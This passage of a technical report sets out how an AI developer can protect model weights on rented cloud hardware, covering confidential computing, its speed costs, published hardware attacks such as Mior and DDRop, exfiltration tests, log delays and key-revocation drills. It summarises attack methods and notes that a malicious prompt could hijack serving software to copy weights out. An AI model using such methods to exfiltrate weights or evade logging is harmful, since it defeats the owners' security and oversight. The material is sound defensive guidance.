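An AI developer using a rented machine is the model provider, and often the application developer as well. Azure, AWS or Google Cloud is the platform operator. If the cloud provider also acts as the key-release authority, it holds two roles that the table lists separately, and the developer has to trust it in both.

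Nvidia thinks the parties can usually agree on signed software and measurements without reading each other's source code, though it accepts that high-security deployments may need a review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the program that handles the weights. The stricter rule makes more sense here, because a single hidden upload command could leak the developer's whole model.

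Nvidia says its design does not protect against vulnerable code in the protected machine, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels or physical attacks. The platform operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

### What AWS means by confidential computing

AWS uses the term "confidential computing" for the isolation its Nitro System provides, which gives AWS staff no tool for reading a virtual machine's memory. Customers can add a Nitro Enclave, a small machine that AWS's hypervisor isolates from one of the customer's own virtual machines. The enclave has no lasting storage or direct network connection, and it can attest to a key service what software it is running.

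An enclave protects its contents from an intruder with full rights on the surrounding virtual machine. But the customer still has to trust AWS, which wrote the hypervisor that isolates the enclave and runs the system that signs the attestation. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the chipmaker vouches for the machine, and the hardware is supposed to keep the memory secret even from a malicious hypervisor.

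Memory encryption therefore adds most against AWS as a company, because changing the hypervisor would no longer be enough to read the weights.

### What developers can rent

A cloud customer can use an accelerator's confidential mode only if the provider offers a machine type that supports it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) reports that Google Cloud required one particular machine type for confidential mode on the H100, with a single H100 and Intel TDX. Azure has offered a similar machine since 2024, with one H100 and an AMD processor that uses SEV-SNP.

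One of these H100s has 80 GB of memory, which is 4 percent of the 2 TB model. Even a model with 40 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill that memory and leave no room for anything else. These machines suit small models or larger ones that the developer has compressed heavily.

Blackwell makes much larger models possible on a single machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran eight B200 accelerators in confidential mode on one server. Each has 183 GB of usable memory, for a total of about 1.46 TB. The trillion-parameter model would not fit at two bytes per weight but would fit easily at one. The test shows that the hardware supports this setup, but it was not run on one of the three big clouds, so a developer would need to confirm that a provider's B200 machines support confidential mode across all eight accelerators.

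Confidential computing is harder across several machines because fast training networks let network cards read accelerator memory directly, while confidential computing is meant to close that memory to other devices. Asad and Grunseid say that traffic between machines is "structurally harder" to handle in confidential mode, but they did not measure it. The H100 generation does not support confidential computing for large training runs, according to elsiejang1, and Blackwell has only begun to support it.

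| Cloud | Nvidia accelerators | The provider's own accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | One H100 with Intel TDX | TPUs had no confidential mode of their own in early 2026 |
| Azure | One H100 with AMD SEV-SNP | Not covered by the comparisons here |
| AWS | Nitro isolation; Nvidia's mode needs confirmation from AWS | Trainium and Inferentia had Nitro isolation but no equivalent of Nvidia's mode in early 2026 |

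For AWS, elsiejang1 says that customers who rent Nvidia accelerators can combine Nitro with Nvidia's confidential mode, but names no machine type that allows it. Until AWS confirms one, a developer should plan on having only Nitro's isolation.

A Google representative told elsiejang1 in October 2025 that the company's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that more demand might get it onto the roadmap. In May 2024, Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with confidential computing under the highest security level in its safety framework.

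Confidential mode on Nvidia machines does little to protect a model that also runs on other kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia accelerators, TPUs and Trainium. A developer could run its most sensitive model only on Nvidia hardware, but would then have fewer machines to choose from.

### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slowed inference by 1 to 40 percent in the available tests, and most of that variation comes from software. Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same server, once with protection on and once with it off. They work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also published the bad results from standard software.

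Wang and colleagues tested a rented machine on Google Cloud and found throughput 17.7 and 21.1 percent higher in normal runs than in confidential ones. Confidential mode therefore reduced normal throughput by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found smaller losses on the H100, and those losses shrank as it handled more requests at once.

| Hardware | Task | Loss of speed | Measured by |
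|---|---|---|---|
| Four B200s, Intel TDX, tuned software | Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, same setup | Same model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, Intel TDX, standard software | Inference | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training, models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
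| One H100, Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Inference, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, same setup | Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Inference | 4–8% | Chrapek |

Confidential mode barely slows the accelerator's arithmetic, and the delay comes from communication. Each command from the processor to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test program that needed 181 commands to produce a token, confidential mode made each token take 2.4 times as long. Recording all the commands in advance and sending them as a single batch reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

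Encrypting the traffic between accelerators is harder to avoid, which explains why eight B200s lose more performance than four. Small workloads also slow down more because they have less arithmetic to overlap with the delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this pattern on the H200 with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

Encryption should not make loading slower, because the network is the bottleneck. A 100 gigabit-per-second network needs 80 seconds to deliver a 1 TB model. Each B200 can receive about 10 GB of encrypted data per second, so eight could load the model in 12.5 seconds if the network could keep up.

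A company with 10,000 accelerators would need to buy about 300 more to make up for a 3 percent loss, and nearly 1,800 more at 15 percent, so tuning the software is well worth the effort. At the measured rates, a 30-day training run would take three to five days longer, but large runs use many machines, and none of these tests measured that setup. Engineers also lose some of their tools for finding slow code, because Nvidia switches off detailed profiling in confidential mode.

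### Attacks by a malicious host

In November 2026 two research teams published attacks that a cloud provider could use against AMD's SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). Both attacks require control of the hypervisor. Mior also requires control of the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and a device such as a graphics card, which any AI server has.

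*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that interferes with the chip while it sets up its memory protections. The host can then read and change the protected machine's memory. It can also make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation of a harmless one. If the developer's key service accepted that attestation, it would send the data keys to the attacker.

The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a current AMD server chip. The team altered the BIOS for the test, which is fair because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even if the BIOS is malicious. Two older generations may also be vulnerable, but the team did not test them.

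*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, exposes less. The attack recovered values, including a disk encryption key, from a protected machine's registers, which are small stores inside a processor core. It can read only limited parts of memory, and the researchers did not use it to forge attestations. But the 500 data keys are tiny and all pass through the processor while the model loads, so this limited access may be enough for a thief.

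AMD lists fixes, dated 12 August, for the chip's own software. It planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, so Mior became public before the last part of its fix was due. The provider has to install these updates. Signed reports include the firmware version, and the developer's verifier should refuse any machine that lacks the fixes, even if this means the model may not start until the provider installs them.

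Mior is one of three such attacks in just over a year, and a developer should expect more. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports that ETH Zurich researchers broke the same memory protections by another route in October 2025, and Microsoft had to update Azure's AMD-based confidential machines. In April 2026, *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, described an attack that also forged attestations, using only software. AMD's fix for that flaw did not stop Mior. Intel TDX currently looks like the safer choice against a provider that attacks only through software.

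### Attacks on the memory bus

Someone with physical access to a server can put a device between the processor and its memory modules. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used one that cost less than $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack extracted secret keys from machines with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker who has an attestation key can sign false reports. Researchers used false reports to make AI programs appear to be running in Nvidia's confidential mode when they had no hardware protection. The weakness was in the processor's memory, but the accelerator's protection also failed because the verifier relies on both chips.

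*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed in September that an even cheaper device can tamper with memory. The parts cost $159, and installing it takes minutes. An attacker who controls the host's software can then do the rest remotely. On Intel TDX, the attacker can read a protected machine's memory in the default mode. A stricter mode prevents this, but the attacker can forge attestations in both modes. The device also interferes with AMD's protected machines.

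| Attack | What the attacker needs | Can it forge attestations? | Response from the chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Yes, on AMD | Firmware fixes, the last planned for December 2026 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Not shown | Chip and platform updates |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and a device costing under $1,000 | Yes, with stolen keys | Intel and AMD treat the attack as out of scope |
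| DDRop | Brief physical access, a $159 device and control of the host | Yes, on Intel TDX | The researchers warned Intel and AMD before publishing |

AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) gave the same reason. Both responses are consistent with the companies' published promises, but those promises exclude an attack that cloud providers are unusually well placed to carry out.

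A thief can forge an attestation report from outside the provider's cloud. If they extract an attestation key from a server at home and steal a login for the developer's key service, they can forge a report that shows genuine hardware and an approved image. A verifier that checks only those things will release the data keys. The developer can make this harder by accepting only chips that the provider has identified as its own, and only requests from the segment's network.

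A related problem is that a client could check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised machine if the connection is diverted. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports this problem in attested TLS, which uses attestation when setting up encrypted connections. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Encrypting each data key with a public key from the signed report should help if the private key is in protected memory, but a forged report would defeat that too.

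### Which adversaries confidential computing stops

Confidential computing helps most against people who can get onto the loading machine but cannot approve a new image. In the earlier example, these were the twelve engineers and eight on-call staff. If the key service accepts only an image with no way to log in or run extra commands, none of them can use the loading machine to get the weights, but the reviewers who approve new images still can.

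| Adversary | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen login | Stops most | Logins that can approve images or change the rules for releasing keys |
| Another customer exploiting a managed service | Stops most | Flaws in services that can reach the key service |
| Another customer on the same host | Slows | Side channels, and flaws such as Skyfall after a break-out |
| One provider operator without access to the server room | Stops most on patched machines | New flaws like Mior |
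| The provider as a company | Slows | It controls the host, the BIOS and the building |
| Someone with physical access | Slows a casual thief | Memory-bus attacks |

A technician acting alone could install a DDRop device but would also need control of the host's software. If the provider gives hardware access and software control to different teams, the attack requires two people or a second break-in. An executive could order both teams to cooperate, and a government could compel them. Confidential computing therefore makes theft by the provider itself harder and increases the number of people who would know about it, but cannot rule it out on hardware that the provider owns.

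The network boundary is still necessary because an approved program can send the weights anywhere the network allows. If an attacker takes over the model-serving software through a malicious prompt or file, the hardware will still attest that the developer's approved image started correctly. It will also prevent the provider from seeing the attacker copy the weights out of memory.

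## Testing the segment and checking the provider's promises

A developer can test most of these controls by trying to steal a worthless file from the segment. The file should contain a long random string that appears nowhere else, so that the tester can search for copies afterwards. The tester also needs a cloud account outside the developer's organisation to stand in for the thief's.

Each attack needs a matching request that should succeed. If a laptop at home fails to read the marked file, either the network rule blocked the request or the tester mistyped the file's name. Reading the same file from a loading machine a minute earlier rules out a typo.

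The best time to run the tests is before any checkpoint is loaded into the segment. After that, the tester should use a duplicate segment, because a boundary test that fails on the live one leaves the real weights exposed. The deployment pipeline can build the duplicate from the same configuration files.

### Acceptance tests

| Attempt | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Read the marked file from a laptop outside the segment | The storage service refuses, and the refusal appears in the segment's log |
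| Upload the file from a machine inside to the unrelated account, once with a company login and once with that account's own login | Both uploads fail, and the endpoint's log shows both |
| Share a snapshot of a disk that holds the file, then copy the snapshot under a new key and share the copy | The provider refuses to share either one and logs both attempts |
| As an ordinary administrator, delete the bucket's network rule, loosen the endpoint policy, attach an internet gateway and switch off a log | All four commands fail, the settings are unchanged, and an alarm reaches the person on call |

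The login on the laptop must have permission to read the file. Otherwise the request fails the permission check and the tester learns nothing about the network rule. Likewise, the administrator in the last two tests should hold every permission in the weight account, so that only the deny rules above the account can stop the commands. On Azure, the snapshot test should also include an attempt to create a download link for the disk.

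### Blocked attempts that leave no record

On AWS, a test can find that a request was blocked but not logged, because file-level logging in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, is optional. It costs $0.10 per 100,000 events. If 200 copies of the model each load 500 shards once a day, with one request per shard, logging costs $0.10 a day. Loading programs often fetch large files in pieces, but even 250 requests per shard would cost $25 a day.

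When an outsider tries to read a file, AWS sends a record of the attempt to the outsider's account and to the bucket owner's. But AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* says that AWS redacts or omits some records of denied requests, so the tester has to check whether the entry is there.

The upload test is less likely to leave a trace. According to AWS, if the endpoint policy refuses a request, S3 doesn't send a CloudTrail record to the requester or the bucket owner. A thief inside the segment could try one outside bucket after another without appearing in the ordinary log. AWS has a separate log for calls through a private endpoint, but its *Logging network activity events* explains that this log is off by default, costs extra and must be set up for each service. Before AWS introduced it, customers had no built-in way to record these refusals.

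The developer should log the calls that an endpoint allows as well as the ones it refuses. If a gap in the endpoint policy lets a thief use personal credentials to upload the weights to a personal bucket, the ordinary record of the upload goes only to the thief's account, because that account is both the requester and the bucket owner. Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events* describes the endpoint log as the only one on AWS that shows this kind of theft.

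### Log delays

The tester should also time how long each entry takes to arrive. CloudTrail usually delivers within about five minutes, though AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* does not guarantee this. The security company Tracebit measured the delay and found AWS's figure accurate. Microsoft says Azure's resource and activity logs take between 30 seconds and 20 minutes.

At 10 Gbit/s, a thief can copy 375 GB in five minutes and 1.5 TB in twenty. An alarm based on these logs therefore comes too late unless an egress limit slows the copying.

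Faults can make the delay much longer. Singleton (2021) reported for Microsoft that some customers' activity logs and alerts ran late during an incident that lasted 22.5 hours. In that time, a thief could copy out about 1 TB at 100 Mbit/s. The limit would have to be just under 20 Mbit/s to keep the thief from getting 200 GB out.

Microsoft says login records can take up to three days to first appear in a newly connected log store, so an entry missing on the first day may not indicate a problem.

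### The key-revocation drill

Disabling the master key is the developer's quickest response to a theft, but running machines may keep their access. The drill measures for how long:

1. Give a test machine its own master key, a disk encrypted under that key and a few dummy shards with client-side encryption.
2. Start three programs that each repeat one action every second. One unwraps a data key, another reads a part of the disk that it hasn't read before, and the last decrypts a shard with a data key it already holds. The disk program needs fresh parts because the machine may keep earlier ones in memory.
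3. Disable the master key and note the time. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* recommends disabling over deleting, which nobody can undo.
4. Record when each program last succeeds.
5. Detach the disk, stop the machine and record the times again.
6. Enable the key and check that everything works.

| Cloud | New requests to the key service | Disk already attached |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Fail almost immediately | Keeps working until someone detaches it |
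| Azure | Measure in the drill | Generally starts failing after an hour; the machine shuts down |
| Google Cloud | Usually fail within a minute, but can work for hours | Measure in the drill |

The Azure figures come from Microsoft, which says the machines will not start again until the customer enables the key or assigns a new one. This is useful in a theft, but anyone who can disable the key can also take the model offline, so the drill needs its own key. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* describes Google's exceptional delay of several hours.

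The program that already holds a data key will probably keep working on all three clouds until the machine stops. The developer should therefore time the whole procedure, from the decision to revoke until the last program fails. The procedure passes if it takes much less time than copying 200 GB through the egress limit, which takes 4.4 hours at 100 Mbit/s. Waiting an hour for Azure's disks to fail would be acceptable at that rate, but at 10 Gbit/s a thief could copy the full 2 TB checkpoint twice in that hour.

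Customers cannot run the drill on keys that AWS owns or manages, because AWS doesn't let customers disable them. In that case, customers can only remove permissions and stop machines.

The developer should also measure how long credentials keep working after they are cancelled, instead of assuming they stop at once. CyberInsider reports that the security company Aikido found deleted Google API keys still working for up to 23 minutes, and that Google declined to change this. The machines that load the weights normally use other credentials, so the developer should test those.

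### What to ask of the provider

No customer can run a drill on the provider's staff or its hypervisor. The available evidence is mostly documents, and the customer has to take much of it on trust:

| Evidence | What it proves | What the customer can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | An outside auditor found that certain controls were working during a certain period | The scope and dates, but not the findings |
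| Design review | The design, as the provider described it, supports the promise | The reasoning, but not whether the live system matches |
| Staff-access log | A recorded access took place, with a stated reason | That an expected entry appears, but not that none are missing |
| Attestation | Which firmware and software a machine started | The signature and measurement, if the customer trusts the chip maker |
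| Notice period | How soon the provider has promised to warn customers | The wording; compliance only after the flaw is public |
| Contract terms | What the customer could sue over | The wording, but rarely a secret breach |

#### Audits and design reviews

Microsoft says that SOC 2 audits, a standard examination by outside accountants, validate its controls on staff access. Such an audit can show that managers approved access requests according to the rules. It is much less likely to find a flaw like CosmosEscape, which a team of specialists found by trying to break in.

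The audit's scope can also depend on where a service runs. AWS Outposts, for example, are AWS machines in a customer's own building. Under AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, a service on AWS's audit list is out of scope when it runs on Outposts, unless the list names Outposts separately. A developer should ask for the report that covers its exact services and locations, and check when the audit period ended.

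A design review examines one system in more depth, but NCC Group based its review of Nitro on interviews and documents and did not test the machines.

#### Staff-access logs

Google turns on Access Transparency by default. Each log entry includes the employee's job family and country, the resource accessed and a reason, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. If the job title is "Support Agent", the actor is an AI system and the entry has no location. The permission "DATA_READ" means the person was allowed to read customer data, but they may not have done so.

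The developer can test the log by opening a support case about the marked file, asking the engineer to look at it and checking that an entry appears with the case number. This tests only the access route that honest staff use. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the log omits access by Google's standard automated systems because several people have reviewed their code. An insider who got a harmful change through that review might therefore copy a file without creating an entry.

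How fully a provider logs its staff's access to data depends on the service. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists storage, virtual machines, TPUs and keys without caveats, but says that staff access to data in Vertex AI, Google's managed AI platform, "isn't always logged".

Microsoft lists storage, virtual machines and OpenAI among the Azure services that Customer Lockbox covers, but not Key Vault. Only people whose approver role was already active when a Lockbox request began can respond to it, so a subscription whose owners have only temporary administrator rights may have nobody who can. The developer can avoid this by permanently giving a few people the separate Lockbox approver role.

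#### Attestation

Attestation is the only item on the list that the developer can check automatically every time a model loads, if it runs its own verifier. But the attestation report covers only what started inside the protected machine. In February 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its confidential containers, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2026-23655* (2026), in which another Azure service had stored sensitive information unencrypted. A correct measurement would probably not have revealed this flaw.

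#### Notice of cross-tenant flaws

Microsoft promises to tell customers of a breach of their data within 72 hours of declaring an incident, according to *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption*. Microsoft decides when to declare one, and may never do so for a flaw with no known victims. The CosmosEscape flaw was publicly disclosed 252 days after Wiz reported it. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) points out how little customers can do while a provider removes a secret shared by the whole service.

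Early notice would still be useful. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that after ChaosDB, Microsoft could not change customers' keys itself and had to email customers asking them to create new ones. The emails went out two weeks after Wiz told Microsoft of the flaw. A large developer could ask for private notice, within days, of any flaw that could have exposed its data, whether or not anyone exploited it. The provider may refuse, since early warnings can leak to attackers before the fix is complete.

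#### Contract terms

AWS's terms promise that AWS will not use a customer's content to compete with that customer's products. This matters particularly to AI companies because Amazon sells its own models. The developer would have difficulty proving a breach. Under the same terms, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers, so they cannot inspect the hardware.

Unless the customer opts out, AWS may keep any file its malware scanner marks as harmful and use it to improve the scanner. A false alarm on an unencrypted shard could therefore leave AWS with a copy that the contract allows, so the developer should opt out. AWS also says that customers should not use preview services to process sensitive data unless it states otherwise, and it limits its liability for a preview service to the fees paid for that service over the previous twelve months. The developer should not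 use the scanner or preview services on the weights without a good reason.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to keep the 2 TB checkpoint in a shared cloud while the model serves customers. Each of the three designs on the right adds to the one before it. All three include the network boundary, the deny rules and hosts that no other cloud customer uses. The last two also keep the master key outside the cloud, behind a separate login system.

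| Adversary | Managed AI service, private endpoint, provider's keys | Own network, customer-managed keys | Plus client-side encryption of stored copies | Plus confidential computing in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen login | Slows: the endpoint blocks remote use, but administrators can reopen access | Stops most: few exits and few people with access | Stops more: reading the bucket is not enough | Stops nearly all: mainly image and key approvers remain |
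| Customer exploiting a managed service | Weak: the service itself can read the weights | Slows: few services to attack, but storage decrypts | Stops most: a storage flaw yields encrypted shards | Stops most: also protects against services that can reach the loading machine |
| Customer on the same host | Unclear: the provider chooses who shares hosts | Stops most: nobody else is on the host | Stops most: the same reason | Stops most: encrypted memory is a second barrier |
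| One provider operator | Varies: depends on the service's own limits on staff | Varies: good on Nitro machines, weaker for storage | Protects stored copies; running model as before | Stops most on patched machines: the host cannot read memory |
| Provider as a company | None: it holds the weights and the keys | None: it runs the key service | Protects stored copies only: loading still exposes the weights | Slows: the company must attack its own hardware |
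| Someone with physical access | Stops drive thieves: memory is still exposed | Stops drive thieves: the same limit | Stops drive thieves: the same limit | Slows: memory-bus attacks remain |

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each control, and a serious configuration mistake would lower any of them. The last column is partly hypothetical, because the developer would first have to find a provider that offers confidential mode on enough accelerators to hold this model.

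### Choosing a design

A managed service is good enough for weights that anyone can download, and for slightly adapted versions of them. It saves engineering work, and a theft would do the owner little harm.

For a secret model, the developer should run its own network and encrypt stored copies client-side. Compared with customer-managed keys alone, client-side encryption improves four of the six rows, including those for both kinds of attack from the provider's side. The extra programming and the key manager are worth paying for even if the only expected attackers are criminals with stolen logins, because they cost little compared with a model that took tens of millions of dollars to train.

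Confidential computing is worth adding to a deployed model if the developer is worried about a rogue operator or a break-in to its own loading machines. With well-tuned software, it requires about 3 percent more accelerators. It is harder to justify for training. If all of GPT-4's reported $78 million training cost had been for accelerator time, the 10 to 13 percent slowdown measured on a single server would have added $9 million to $12 million.

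Nothing in the table stops the provider, or a state that can compel it, from reaching a running model. If the developer has to defend against either, it should keep its most valuable checkpoints out of shared clouds. This is most practical for an unreleased model. One copy of the 2 TB model needs eleven accelerators, which the developer can put in a building it controls. Serving the same model to millions of people takes far more hardware than most developers own, so releasing it usually means accepting some risk from the provider.

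An Outposts rack is only a partial substitute. The developer guards the building, but AWS still supplies the software, its staff must be able to enter for repairs, and the developer is not allowed to open the equipment.

Old checkpoints can stay in a shared cloud as encrypted shards if the developer encrypted them elsewhere and no machine on that cloud has ever held the data keys. A model trained there doesn't meet this condition, because the provider's machines had its weights in memory for the whole run. Moving it out afterwards still shortens the time in which an attack could succeed, but researchers who study the model's internals then have to share the few machines at the new site.
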